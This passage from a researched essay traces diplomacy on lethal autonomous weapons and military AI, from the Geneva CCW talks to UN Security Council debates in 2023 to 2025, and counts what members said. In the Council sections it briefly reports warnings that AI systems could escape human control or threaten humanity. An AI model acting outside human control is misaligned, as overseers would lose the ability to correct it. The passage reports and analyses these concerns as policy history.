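States added principle (c) in 2019, and the ICRC (2019) welcomed it. Article 36 (2019), the group that had coined the term "meaningful human control", was less impressed and stressed that the new list differed from the previous year's by only one paragraph. It also criticised France and Germany, which had wanted a political declaration on autonomous weapons and now presented the principles as one. The list forbids no weapon, and almost every entry either restates existing law or recommends considering an issue.

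Several entries would apply to general-purpose models with little rewording. Later debates about frontier AI also covered responsibility across the life cycle, security against hacking, acquisition by terrorists and risk assessment before deployment. Diplomats who had absorbed these entries had learned some useful ways of thinking about those issues.

Principle (j), by contrast, treats civilian AI as a benefit to protect from arms control. In 2018 delegates had listed damage to public confidence in civilian uses among the possible harms of autonomous weapons. Regulating civilian software was outside a CCW group's role, so the principle was a sensible limit on its work. But a delegate who learned about AI only from these meetings would have heard of its civilian uses mainly as something to leave alone. The GGE itself does not seem to have confused its subject with the whole field of AI, since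 its 2018 report places the talks within "broader policy work" on the combined effects of emerging technologies.

### Briefings, papers and exercises

Teaching began before the first official meeting. In March 2014 the ICRC brought together officials from 21 states and 13 independent experts, and in May it gave the CCW's delegates a summary, which ICRC papers describe as "a resource for States". Research institutes and governments held other workshops that winter in France, London and New York, and at the US Naval War College.

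At the May meeting, outside experts opened each thematic session, then governments commented and asked questions. Going by the affiliations Wareham gives, fourteen of the eighteen experts came from Europe or North America, three from Asia and one from Africa. The choice of experts affected what diplomats learned. All three speakers on the first legal panel thought autonomous weapons were not inherently unlawful, and Docherty had to point out from the floor that other lawyers disagreed.

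The engineers mostly urged caution. Raja Chatila, a French roboticist, told delegates that machines would not understand complex, changing situations in the near future. In the best-attended debate, Ronald Arkin argued that well-designed robots might save civilians, while Noel Sharkey, the chair of ICRAC, argued that no reliable method existed for making them tell civilians from fighters. No one responded when the meeting's chair asked for questions.

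Paul Scharre, a US defence analyst, asked delegates not to anthropomorphise machines, and four years later that advice became a guiding principle. The principle could as easily have come from a government as from Scharre, since the US delegation made a similar point in the same session.

Later briefings covered AI itself in more detail. In *Confronting reality*, Acheson (2017) summarized the GGE's first technology panel as saying that engineers could almost build autonomous weapons but could not program them with the human judgement that the law requires. In April 2018 Pascale Fung, an AI researcher in Hong Kong, described the shift from hand-written rules to machine learning and worried about systems whose decisions nobody could explain. Mary Cummings of Duke University said that armed forces were asking companies for help because civilian firms led in AI. That August, Gautam Shroff of the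 Indian company Tata Consultancy Services warned that otherwise accurate deep-learning systems make glaring errors with great confidence.

Well before ChatGPT, delegates had heard that modern AI is opaque, that it can be confidently wrong and that private companies lead in making it. These warnings also apply to chatbots, but the discussion kept returning to weapons, as the agenda required. Some delegates may have seen that the warnings applied more widely, though the GGE's reports would be unlikely to show it.

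AI researchers also addressed governments outside the Geneva meetings. In July 2015, after the second expert meeting, the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit concerned with advanced AI, published an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. Thousands of researchers and others signed it. They mainly feared an arms race that would make the weapons cheap and common. They argued that such weapons, unlike nuclear bombs, need no rare materials and would therefore reach terrorists, dictators and anyone planning an ethnic massacre.

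This argument still holds if sensors improve, unlike the campaigners' claim that machines cannot recognise civilians, because better sensors would make a cheap assassination drone more dangerous. The researchers also feared that AI weapons would turn the public against AI and deprive society of its benefits, a concern close to the one behind principle (j).

Six months earlier, the institute had published another open letter, on research to make increasingly capable AI reliable and beneficial. Some people signed both letters, so at least some of the signatories saw dangers beyond weapons. They raised the issue of weapons in a public debate where a weapons treaty was already under discussion. In August 2017, founders of AI and robotics companies, including Elon Musk, addressed a further letter directly to the CCW, warning of a "third revolution in warfare", as quoted in Lawfare.

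Diplomats did much of their learning by listening to experts and writing their own statements. Germany's foreign office funded a scientific panel, iPRAW, to support the talks, and Digital Watch's *The human role in LAWS* (2018) describes its engineers, lawyers and former soldiers presenting a report on human control at the GGE. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *75th UN Assembly* (2020) reports that 16 states raised autonomous weapons at the General Assembly in 2013, 49 in 2018 and 42 in 2019. Someone in each ministry had to draft the statement and get colleagues to approve it, and the official who wrote the next year's probably started from that text.

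Repetition could teach diplomats only so much. Surber (2018), who followed the August 2018 session for the ICT4Peace Foundation, called for more engaged technologists and for dialogue in place of monologues. One way to encourage such dialogue was a table-top exercise, in which participants talk through an imagined operation and decide what they would do at each step. This makes it harder to rely on agreed phrases. UNIDIR ran an exercise on the human element for Latin American and Caribbean states in September 2020, with support from Brazil's foreign ministry. Brazil had also held a seminar at its naval war college in Rio that February to encourage discussion among the main participants in the talks, according to FUNAG's *Rio Seminar on Autonomous Weapons Systems*.

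Newcomers could later learn the subject from a short guide, Future of Life Institute's *A Diplomat's Guide to Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024), which explains the accountability gap, lists governments' positions and answers common questions. It is also a work of advocacy. It defines autonomous weapons as ones that select and apply force to targets "without human control", while the Pentagon's definition refers only to human intervention. A reader who accepts the guide's wording has already accepted that the weapons are uncontrolled. The guide also lists as a "myth" the belief that the CCW is the appropriate forum, which is very close to guiding principle (k).

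### Who spoke, and who had been listening

The political scientist Ingvild Bode studied whether poorer countries were shaping these talks or merely attending them. For *Norm-making and the Global South* (2019), she counted formal contributions to the seven meetings between May 2014 and March 2019, observed two GGE sessions and interviewed two experts. Contributions from the Global South doubled between 2014 and 2018. The number of ban supporters who spoke rose from five to eighteen over the same years, most of them developing countries.

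One interviewee told Bode that developing countries at first saw autonomous weapons as science fiction that did not affect them. Pakistan was the exception, partly because foreign drones had already killed people on its territory. By November 2017 the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing states, was urging a ban. In April 2018 the African Group called it "inhumane, abhorrent, repugnant" to let machines decide who lives or dies.

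Bode concludes that these governments were trying to make international norms, a role that scholars usually give to Western states. She objects to commentators who say they cooperated with campaigners because they lacked information. Her figures support the claim that they became more active, but not that they became equal participants. Of the CCW's 72 parties in the Global South, 39 (54 per cent) had contributed, compared with 66 per cent of the other 53 parties. A count of speeches also cannot distinguish a position that a ministry worked out for itself from a paragraph borrowed from an NGO.

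Delegations also still faced practical obstacles. In 2019 the GGE held three of its ten days as informal sessions without interpretation, and France complained that this gave delegations unequal chances to attend and to speak in their preferred language. Small missions that managed to follow the talks had put real effort into them, so it is worth looking closely at what those states said when the UN took up general-purpose AI.

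### Three systems and one test

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) adds "identify" to the select-and-engage test and requires a system to be a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other technology. An army might destroy the same missile launcher with help from three different systems.

A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles until it finds a target. Suppose a crew sends one over a valley to look for launchers. Its camera picks out a shape, its software matches the shape to a launcher, and it dives. It has identified, selected and engaged the target with nobody intervening, so it passes every part of the test. If the crew switches to a mode in which an operator must confirm the target, a person has intervened in that attack. But the draft covers weapons that "can" act without intervention, so the aircraft would arguably still count as an autonomous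 weapon. Diplomats understood this kind of system clearly, and the talks were largely about it.

A target-recommendation tool at a headquarters compares satellite pictures, intercepted calls and past movements, and produces a ranked list of targets with a launcher at the top. An officer approves the entry and a pilot bombs the launcher. The tool identifies the target and does much of the selecting, but it does not engage the target, and a person formally decides. It therefore fails the test for an autonomous weapon, even if the officer approves every entry within seconds.

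In 2018 delegates discussed whether "a learning system that offers options" fell under the GGE's mandate, and they mentioned the connection between lethal systems and non-lethal decision support. The philosopher Dominique Lambert explained to them the difference between assisting a decision and taking one. This distinction helped identify what was special about autonomous weapons, but it also classed decision-support tools as safer. People outside the meetings used the term "autonomous" more loosely. The Carnegie Endowment lists Gospel, a targeting system that Israel has used in Gaza, beside the Kargu-II, a Turkish loitering munition, among weapons that may have "some autonomous capabilities".

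Suppose a staff officer gives a general-purpose language model the intelligence reports, a list of available aircraft and the commander's aims, and asks for three strike plans. Within a minute, the model proposes the launcher as a target, suggests a route and a time, and estimates the risk to a nearby village. The commander picks one of the plans. Like the recommendation tool, the model fails the test because it has engaged nothing and a person has made the decision. But it may have influenced more of the operation than the munition did, because it helped decide whether to attack, when and with what.

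The language model is also harder to catch by other means, because the army may have acquired it as office software. An army buys a targeting tool for targeting, so its lawyers might examine that tool under principle (e) as part of a new method of warfare.

Nobody could have shown delegates such a model in 2019, but their phrase about a learning system that offers options describes it fairly well. The test they adopted covers the model only if an engineer connects its output to the launch controls, which makes it one of the weapon's "technological components".

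## 2020 to 2022: Critics say the question had been drawn too narrowly

By 2020 delegates in Geneva had spent six years on autonomous weapons, and some people who followed the talks thought this focus left out too much. Researchers on military practice argued that weapons already in service had weakened human control. A scholar at Durham University argued that the debate ignored the people most likely to face these weapons. Writers close to the US armed forces complained that talk of killer robots drew attention away from most of what armies do with AI. None of these critics dealt mainly with general-purpose models, so a foreign ministry that accepted all their criticisms would still have had little reason to study such models.

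### Air-defence crews and the time they have

A missile that skims the waves gives a warship very little time to react, so from the late 1970s navies installed gun and missile systems that can detect, track and fire on such threats automatically. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) argues that these air-defence systems had made the operator's role almost a formality decades before diplomats began to discuss autonomous weapons.

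They catalogued 28 systems, which at least 60 states have operated. They used public material: manufacturers' brochures, defence ministries' factsheets, think-tank reports, press coverage and existing databases. For each system they recorded which steps the machine performs and, where they could find out, how soon it fires after detecting a target. They then examined five shoot-downs for which investigators and journalists had uncovered more about what the crew did. Bode had also observed GGE sessions for her earlier study of the Global South, so she knew how delegates talked about control.

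For several short-range systems, including the Goalkeeper and the Russian Pantsir-S1, the reported time is about six seconds. That figure is for automatic mode, in which the system fires unless the operator stops it. The operator therefore has at most about six seconds to notice the target, question it and stop the shot. In manual mode, a person must authorise the launch, but the time can still be short.

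| Shoot-down | System | Deaths | What is known about the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Aegis, on USS Vincennes | 290 | Four minutes from first radar contact to firing. The crew misread a correct display |
| British Tornado and US F-18 (two incidents), 2003 | Patriot | 3 in total | About one minute in the Tornado case. The software took the jet for a missile |
| Malaysia Airlines 17, 2014 | Buk | 298 | Mode unknown. The launcher apparently worked without its usual radar and command vehicles |
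| Ukraine International 752, 2020 | Tor-M1 | 176 | About ten seconds. Iran said the operator took the airliner for a cruise missile |

The Tornado is the clearest case. Patriot's software classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars like Patriot's own. The software's criteria covered such missiles worldwide, although the crew needed to recognise only the ones Iraq had. An electronic query asking whether the aircraft was friendly got no reply. The officer who decided to fire was 22 and had just finished training. The US Army had taught crews to react quickly and trust the system, and it had cut their training as its confidence in automation grew. A person did make the decision, but with no good basis for overruling the software. US law has required an "affirmative human decision" for such launches since 1987. John Hawley, an army psychologist who worked on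 Patriot for years, thought a "warm body" at the console was enough to satisfy that requirement.

Automation's share of the blame is harder to judge in the Vincennes case. The ship's Aegis system showed the airliner climbing, but the crew told the captain it was descending. Aegis had automatically given the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to a US Navy plane that was landing on a carrier, which may explain the mistake. A nearby American ship without Aegis had the same radar data and did not fire. Bode and Watts attribute the disaster mainly to the complexity of the interaction between crew and machine. But the Vincennes was also fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. It was on the first combat deployment of any Aegis cruiser, and the US had loosened its rules of engagement after an Iraqi attack on another American ship.

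All five cases are failures, so they cannot show how often operators catch errors. The Iranian operator's mistake suggests the system was in manual mode, because the software would probably not have confused an airliner with a cruise missile, which flies very differently. Bode and Watts call their catalogue only indicative, because manufacturers have reasons to exaggerate or play down autonomy and armies keep their rules for opening fire secret. There is strong evidence that a person can approve an attack without exercising much judgement, but weaker evidence for Bode and Watts's larger claim that human control has declined steadily across air defence.

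Giving people more time also has a drawback. After the 2003 incidents the US Army required Patriot crews to get the air force's specific authorisation before firing, which, Hawley wrote, "took Patriot out of the fight" because ballistic missiles arrive too quickly. A treaty could outlaw much of missile defence if it required real deliberation before every shot, but would impose very little if it accepted a six-second veto. Bode and Watts propose that operators must understand how the system picks targets, know the situation around them, and be able to question the system's output. They don't say how a ship's crew could do all this in six seconds, and they seem to accept that some existing systems would fail to meet these requirements.

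### Can practice set the standard before diplomats do?

Bode drew a broader theory from cases like these. Scholars usually look for new international norms in public debate, where governments argue over a standard and some of them then adopt it. Bode and Huelss (2018) argued in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* that norms can also grow out of what armed forces do. Engineers design a console with a veto button, instructors train crews to trust it, crews use it for years, and a small human role comes to seem normal without anyone defending it in public. Bode presented the argument in a November 2021 lecture, the Asser Institute's *Which practices shape norms?* (2021), and developed it in a journal article, *Practice-Based and Public-Deliberative Normativity* (Bode, 2023). The article finds that participants in the GGE treated autonomous weapons as a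 future problem. When existing systems came up, participants ignored them, distanced themselves from them or spoke of them approvingly, but did not scrutinise them.

Even the campaigners came to accept some existing weapons. "Losing Humanity", the 2012 report that launched the public campaign, had criticised the American Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome for leaving operators only seconds to override the computer. By 2020 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots was writing that both "seem to function within the bounds of meaningful human control", because they operate in fairly controlled settings, fire at munitions and allow an override. The change was probably tactical, since few governments would join a ban that disarmed their own ships.

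This is good evidence that people on both sides of the debate set air defence aside. But diplomats did not ignore existing weapons altogether. In 2018 they examined an anti-tank shell that had been in service for fifteen years. To show that the six-second veto became the accepted standard for new weapons, one would still need drafts or speeches in which governments cited air defence as the model for human control. Armed forces also sometimes learned from failures. After the Vincennes disaster, the US Navy spent seven years on research and redesigned the Aegis displays, but it kept the automation, roughly as Bode would predict.

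Her criticism extended the debate to older weapons. In *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, Bode and Watts applied it to another class of weapon already in use. Much of what they described would also apply to decision-support software, which diplomats took up later: operators trust the machine too much, have too little time, and cannot see how it reached its answer. In June 2026 Bode (2026) told a UN exchange on military AI that control depends on "human agency", a person's capacity to act intentionally and affect the outcome.

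### Whose judgement counts

Williams (2021), in *Locating LAWS*, asked who the human in "meaningful human control" was supposed to be. He reviewed writing in security studies, law and ethics, and engineering, and concluded that nearly all of it assumed that this human was a rational, detached holder of individual rights and, in effect, a white Western man. Experts of this kind would define control, exercise it and judge whether others had failed to do so. People in places where the United States had already used armed drones, such as Pakistan, Somalia and Yemen, were the most likely to live under autonomous weapons but had no say.

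Williams found no interest in how people who had lived under drones thought about human control, and his point is that others can therefore only guess at their views. They might want a person to approve every strike, or they might care more about the aircraft circling overhead all day or about who answers to the family after a strike.

Williams thinks consultation alone would not close the gap. The law of armed conflict starts from individuals who hold rights, whereas Daoist, Confucian and Andean traditions base a person's moral standing on relationships with other people and sometimes with the natural world. He doesn't work out what these traditions would imply for a weapons rule, and it is hard to see how a treaty drafter could use them as they stand.

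Williams's article is a conceptual review of published work. He did not interview or survey diplomats, so he cannot say what they believed, and he calls for empirical research himself. One of his anonymous reviewers, a self-described long-standing participant in the CCW, said that delegates discussed control without any prior assumptions about what a human is. Williams took this as a sign of the closed thinking he was criticising. His reply makes his claim difficult to test, because it treats a delegate's denial as evidence for the claim.

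Williams has some evidence from the talks. Venezuela, speaking for the Non-Aligned Movement, and Brazil and Sri Lanka, speaking for themselves, relied on humanitarian law and warnings about arms races, much as European delegates did. Williams reads this as proof that they were all arguing within the same narrow limits. But the CCW is a treaty about the law of armed conflict, so delegates who want to win an argument there will cite that law whatever else they believe.

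Bode had shown that the governments of these regions were active in the debate, which is hard to reconcile with any suggestion that Western states monopolised it. Williams could answer that Pakistan's foreign ministry does not represent villagers living under drones. The governments also disagreed with one another. The Arms Control Association's *The Global South and Autonomous Weapons Controls* places Türkiye among the opponents of new law and notes that the Turkish company STM makes the Kargu attack drone.

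Some of the missing voices have a more practical explanation. *Strained missions*, a study based on interviews with diplomats in Geneva, describes small states in the Global South that struggled to take part because they had few experts, little money and limited power in the process. If that was the main obstacle, more staff and travel funds would help a good deal, though they would do less for people whom no ministry had thought to ask.

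### The ordinary uses of military AI

In 2022 Hitoshi Nasu, a law professor at the US military academy at West Point, and Colonel Christopher Korpela, who directed its robotics centre, criticised the debate on different grounds. In *Stop the “Stop the Killer Robot” Debate*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, they complained that killer robots had dominated public conversation about military AI for almost a decade, although the military's expected uses of AI were more varied and less dramatic.

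The critics were right that militaries use AI in varied ways. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office, reports that the British army used AI in a 2021 exercise in Estonia to help soldiers understand their surroundings, and that the American Project Maven aims to speed up the analysis of images and video. Nobody would call such software a killer robot, but POST lists identifying targets among the things it can do, so an "ordinary" use may be only a step or two away from an attack.

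Nasu and Korpela say little about these uses. They spend most of their article arguing against a ban, and nearly all of their examples are weapons. They argue that existing law already forbids weapons that behave unpredictably, that commanders remain accountable because they decide what to arm and where to send it, and that better sensors could stop an attack when civilians appear. They also point out that surface-to-air missiles and loitering munitions already operate without a human in the loop and that no treaty forbids them on those grounds. To them, this long use suggests that such weapons are acceptable. Bode and Watts start from much the same fact but reach the opposite conclusion, and Bode thinks long use allows a questionable practice to escape examination.

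Supporters of a treaty can reasonably reply that governments can negotiate over giving up one kind of weapon, but hardly over every military use of AI. Campaigners originally made a single demand for much the same reason. This justifies keeping the treaty narrow but not leaving the rest of military AI undiscussed, since governments could have taken that up in another forum without affecting the negotiations.

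Limiting the talks to autonomous weapons did not guarantee success either. Rosert and Sauer noted in 2020 that even with this narrow subject, the feasibility of binding arms control was in dispute. Nasu and Korpela thought it impossible unless states shared a political interest, and the outcome of the CCW's most recent conference supported their view.

### The December 2021 review conference

The CCW's parties review the treaty every five years. When they met to do so on 13 December 2021, with the French ambassador Yann Hwang presiding, supporters of new law hoped to turn the GGE's discussions into negotiations. About 30 states wanted a ban. Others had proposed milder measures. France and Germany had suggested a clear commitment to human control, while Australia, Canada, Japan, Britain and the United States had suggested a guide to good practice.

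Russia opposed a treaty, a new protocol, a political declaration and even a voluntary code of conduct, all of which needed consensus. The United States, India and Israel also thought new law premature, so Russian consent alone would not have been enough for a treaty mandate, though it might have allowed one of the weaker options.

The parties renewed the GGE and asked it to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". This mandate let the group keep discussing a legal instrument but did not instruct it to negotiate one. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the Sixth CCW Review Conference* records that on the last day Switzerland delivered a joint statement for sixteen states, including Brazil, Mexico, South Africa and eleven European countries, and Uruguay delivered another for thirteen. The size of these coalitions made no difference because decisions required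 consensus.

Russia's delegates had argued for years that fully autonomous weapons did not exist, that existing law would cover them if they ever did, and that the talks were "speculative discussions divorced from reality". They accepted that people should keep control over machines but insisted that each state decide how. Russia had conceded in 2017 that "meaningful human control" might be a useful idea, but by 2019 it called such terms subjective and unrelated to law. Its delegates also praised the autonomous systems already in service for defence, counter-terrorism and mine clearance but refused to count any of them as the weapons under discussion, which is the distancing that Bode describes.

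Many scholars of Russian foreign policy see the pursuit of status as its main motive, and Russia's statements in the CCW fit that view. Its delegates repeatedly warned that a group of states would "politicise" the subject and divide weapons into good and bad ones to suit themselves. They defended the CCW as the right forum, where the consensus rule gives Russia a veto and so equal standing with any other great power. Russia may also have wanted to build these weapons without restrictions, since it was investing heavily in military robots and trailed the United States and China in AI. But a country that believes it is behind also has a reason to want limits on the leaders, and Russia never asked for any.

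Status probably explains Russia's attachment to the forum better than it explains its opposition to every rule. A government that trails its rivals may still reject limits if it expects to catch up or doubts that the others would comply. Public statements can't show whether Russia wanted status or military advantage, because officials who care only about military advantage still have good reason to talk about sovereignty and fairness. Russia may have wanted both, and either motive would have made it hard to persuade with humanitarian arguments.

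Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 made matters worse. When the GGE met that March, delegates spent their time on procedure. The Russian delegation complained that European Union restrictions discriminated against it, and it opposed holding most of the session formally.

### Why the argument stayed on definitions

Russia wanted to agree on a definition of autonomous weapons first, whereas most other parties thought they could do without one or were content to focus on selecting and attacking targets. The definition's wording would determine which weapons any rule could cover. Enemark, in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, told a British parliamentary committee that the Red Cross's broader definition covers some existing systems that Britain's more demanding one seems to exclude. A House of Lords committee had warned in 2018 that Britain's definition hampered efforts to agree on an international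 one.

Sullivan defends this work in *Laying Down the LAWS*, arguing that the search for a definition helps create norms even without a binding treaty. The argument has some merit, since governments that debate what counts as such a weapon have to say in public which machines worry them. But it depends on armies waiting for a definition before they use such weapons. Bode et al. (2023) point out that while the talks stalled, armed forces were reportedly increasing their use of loitering munitions, some of which might meet the definition delegates were still trying to write.

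## 2023 to 2025: What governments said when general-purpose AI reached the UN

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Eight months later the UN Security Council held its first meeting on AI, and it returned to the subject in December 2024 and September 2025. The Council deals with international peace and security, which tilts any debate on AI towards war, but much less than the GGE's mandate did. Ministers could talk about whatever worried them most, whether that was killer robots, deepfakes or machines that nobody could switch off. Because they had this choice, their statements are better evidence of how governments understood AI than the statements made in Geneva.

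### July 2023: Jack Clark and Yi Zeng

James Cleverly, the British foreign secretary, chaired the UN Security Council's meeting on 18 July 2023, when Britain held the Council's monthly rotating presidency. According to the official record, *9381st meeting* (2023), two outside experts briefed the members: Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

Clark described two dangers, misuse and unpredictability, and did not mention autonomous weapons. He said a system that helps a scientist understand biology may also help somebody make a biological weapon. He compared AI development to building engines without understanding combustion, and warned that a model may show faults after release that its developers missed. A small number of companies made these systems, and governments had no agreed way to test them. Clark wanted states to learn to measure what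 a model can do, and where it fails, before they attempted grand policies.

Zeng told the Council that people must have effective control of all AI-enabled weapons, which meant not overloading the operator. He also said that AI carries a risk of human extinction in both the near and long term. He argued that nobody had yet given a superintelligent system any practical reason to protect people.

The governments that spoke next varied in how much attention they gave autonomous weapons. Japan's state minister for foreign affairs used military AI as his example of why the technology needs the rule of law, and he promised to keep contributing to rules on autonomous weapons in the CCW. He also talked about terrorists misusing AI and the G7's work on generative AI. Mozambique's deputy foreign minister said some models had shown capabilities beyond their creators' understanding and control. If credible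 evidence of an existential risk emerged, he said, states should negotiate a treaty to govern and monitor AI. He did not mention autonomous weapons, and neither did the minister from the United Arab Emirates, who spoke about disinformation, attacks on infrastructure and bias. Cleverly listed accountability for lethal decisions alongside disinformation and weapons of mass destruction, and he announced the AI safety summit that Britain held at Bletchley that autumn.

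Other members stayed closer to the Geneva agenda. Brazil recalled the idea of "meaningful human control", and Malta wanted a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, according to the UN press summary *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*. Ecuador called the "robotization of conflict" an "existential challenge", using an adjective that AI researchers usually reserve for threats to all of humanity.

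The press summary is too condensed to give a reliable count. It omits Japan's commitment on autonomous weapons. Mozambique made its statement conditional on credible evidence emerging, but the summary reports that such evidence exists. The 2023 speeches are more useful as examples, and they show that some governments had understood the new subject within months of ChatGPT's release.

Leaders had even more freedom that September in the General Assembly's annual debate, where each government picks its own topics. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, warned of AI-driven wars and of what might be a greater threat, self-taught machines that could come to control people. Britain's deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, devoted much of his speech to AI and argued that global regulation was falling behind the technology. President Biden spoke about AI more briefly and said that people must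 govern it, not the other way round. Israel and Britain had both been reluctant to support new law on autonomous weapons in Geneva, so a government could resist a weapons treaty and still see wider dangers in AI. Others openly disputed the idea of existential risk, and the Council later heard from two of them.

### December 2024: a sceptical briefer

The United States made a meeting on AI one of the signature events of its Security Council presidency in December 2024, as Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) noted on the eve of the meeting. Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired it. Yann LeCun, chief AI scientist at Meta, and Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, briefed the Council.

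LeCun saw no evidence that current AI posed an existential risk, or even a much greater threat than search engines and textbooks. He expected machines to surpass human intelligence eventually but to remain under control, because guardrails would shape their behaviour much as laws shape people's. He asked governments not to let regulation hinder open-source models, which Meta was distributing. Li was more worried about the concentration of computing power in a few companies and countries. She named "the misuse of autonomous systems" as a risk, alongside biased algorithms and disinformation, but did not dwell on it.

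At the UN Security Council's *9821st meeting* (2024), South Korea's ambassador said that future threats could come from "AI being out of human control" as well as from people abusing it. Neither briefer had argued that AI might escape human control. Slovenia repeated Guterres's description of AI as an existential threat, then discussed present dangers, citing reports that AI was identifying targets in Gaza.

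Blinken mentioned cyberattacks, surveillance of journalists and dissidents, and the risk that a malfunctioning algorithm in a weapon might start a conflict by accident. He discussed human control only over nuclear weapons, citing a recent agreement between Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping. Most of his remedies for civilian AI were addressed to companies: safety tests, public reports on a model's limitations, and stronger protection of models against hackers.

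Russia used the Geneva talks as a reason to keep the subject out of the Council. Its ambassador, Vasily Nebenzia, argued that the GGE was already the place to discuss military AI and had yet to agree on even basic terminology. He called moving the discussion elsewhere "premature to say the least". Russia made the same argument in 2025.

This looks like displacement, because Russia was citing the weapons talks to discourage discussion of AI in another forum. But the GGE argument applied only to military AI. Russia supported UN work on other aspects of AI, and in 2025 it complained that Western states had too many seats on the Council. It would probably have objected to a Council role even if the GGE had never existed.

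### September 2025: Bengio's warning and the American reply

South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, chaired the third debate on 24 September 2025. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, and Yejin Choi of Stanford briefed the Council. The United Nations' automatic transcript, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, records their speeches but garbles names and some other words.

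Bengio said that if current trends continued, some AI systems could surpass most people at most cognitive tasks in as little as five years, or perhaps ten. Scientists, he said, did not know how to build systems that would reliably follow instructions or avoid harming people. He presented three risks from his report: AI could concentrate economic, political or military power in a few hands, help malicious actors make chemical and biological weapons or attack computer networks, and eventually operate "irreversibly outside of anyone's control". Governments should prepare for the last risk, he said, even if it was unlikely. He also asked for research on verification, so that countries that distrust one another could check compliance with an AI agreement, as they had learned to do with nuclear weapons.

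Choi was concerned instead that a few companies in a few countries build the most advanced models, which work less well in many languages other than English. She asked for public computing resources and for smaller models that more researchers could build. Many of the governments that spoke after her, especially African ones, spent more time on this kind of inequality than on either autonomous weapons or loss of control.

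Lee compared AI to a tiger cub, an image he credited to the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, and warned of what might happen if AI escaped human control. Britain's deputy prime minister, David Lammy, told the Council that superintelligence was "on the horizon" and that malign actors might gain access to new chemical and biological weapons, but he did not mention autonomous weapons.

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, rejected any attempt by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. He listed "so-called existential risk" among the ideological fixations that he thought endangered progress. He did not mention autonomous weapons or human control of force, although nine months earlier Blinken had at least insisted on human control of nuclear weapons. The change of administration probably explains most of the difference. It may also matter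 that a technology official spoke this time, not the secretary of state.

### Counting the speeches

The count below is this reference's own. It covers the fifteen Council members at each of the two later debates and excludes the briefers, Guterres and visiting governments. A single phrase is enough for a speech to count as raising a topic. A speech raises weapons if it mentions autonomous weapons or says that people must control the use of force, including nuclear force. It raises misuse if it names AI as a means of spreading disinformation, attacking computer networks, helping terrorists or criminals, or making weapons of mass destruction. It raises loss of control if it treats AI that escapes human control, or that threatens humanity's existence, as a real possibility.

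| Members, out of 15, who raised | December 2024 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons or human control of force | 11 | 11 |
| Misuse | 10 | 13 |
| Loss of control or a threat to humanity's existence | 2 | 3 |
| Weapons together with misuse or loss of control | 8 | 10 |
| Weapons but neither of the other dangers | 3 | 1 |

Six members raised the subject of weapons in both 2024 and 2025: China, France, Guyana, Russia, Sierra Leone and Slovenia. Five others did so in 2024 (Ecuador, Japan, Malta, Mozambique and the United States) and another five in 2025 (Algeria, Denmark, Pakistan, Panama and Somalia). South Korea and Slovenia raised loss of control in both years, and Russia also raised it in 2025, warning that a race to develop AI could endanger humanity's future.

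China, Malta and Russia raised only weapons in 2024, and only Algeria did in 2025. Each of these four speeches could reasonably be classified either way. China, for example, mentioned hackers but did not clearly say that they would use AI, and Russia said that AI must not dominate human beings, which could be a warning about loss of control or just a slogan. If all four speeches counted as raising another danger too, eleven members would have raised both kinds in each year, and none would have raised only weapons.

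So the speeches give little support to the claim that diplomats equated AI risk with autonomous weapons. Most members who mentioned the weapons also mentioned another danger, usually disinformation or cyberattacks. Experience in the GGE doesn't seem to have narrowed what governments said. France, which chaired the first Geneva talks, spoke about both lethal weapons and generative AI in disinformation campaigns. Britain, which had taken part in the GGE for years, didn't mention autonomous weapons in either of its later speeches.

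The misuse figure may, however, overstate how familiar governments were with general-purpose AI. Disinformation and cyberattacks were on the UN's agenda long before ChatGPT, and a speaker could simply add a mention of AI to an existing paragraph on either. A stricter test would count only speeches that mentioned loss of control or AI's role in weapons of mass destruction, two of the dangers Clark and Bengio had focused on. Two members mentioned either danger in 2024 (South Korea and Slovenia), and five did in 2025 (the same two plus Britain, Guyana and Russia). Eleven members raised autonomous weapons or human control of force in each year. By this measure, autonomous weapons were still a much better established subject, though the gap had narrowed.

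The change between the two years is easy to overstate, because five of the Council's fifteen members were replaced in between. Among the ten that sat both times, the number raising misuse rose only from seven to eight, and the number raising weapons stayed at seven.

### Why a speech is weak evidence of what a diplomat thought

Several offices usually approve a minister's speech to the Council. One office may supply a paragraph on autonomous weapons and another a paragraph on disinformation, so a speech that covers both does not prove that anyone in the ministry had thought about them together. Japan's 2024 speech seems to reflect this division of work between officials. Japan discussed civilian AI under the G7's code of conduct for developers and then, separately, military AI, saying that the GGE should keep its central role.

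The country that convenes a debate also influences what the others say. Britain circulated a concept note four days before the 2023 meeting. The UN Security Council's *Letter dated 14 July 2023 from the Permanent Representative* (2023) gives the note's purpose as "to guide the discussions", and Mozambique cited the note with approval in its speech. South Korea's description of the 2025 debate listed generative models, decision-support systems and weapon platforms side by side, which encouraged speakers to mention all three. Most delegations are more willing to follow such notes than Russia, which refused to follow the American one in 2024 and mocked it.

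The briefers seem to have had less influence. LeCun dismissed existential risk in his 2024 briefing to the Council and Bengio gave a detailed warning about loss of control in 2025, but the number of members raising the danger barely changed. Delegations write most of their speeches before they hear the briefings. Slovenia's president, however, responded directly to Bengio on transparency and trust between countries.

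Omissions are the hardest part of these speeches to interpret. A government may leave out loss of control because it has never heard of the problem, finds it implausible, or thinks the Security Council is the wrong place to discuss it. Kratsios had plainly heard of existential risk and rejected it. For most of the others, a speech of a few minutes is too short to show which explanation is right.

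### Old vocabulary for new systems

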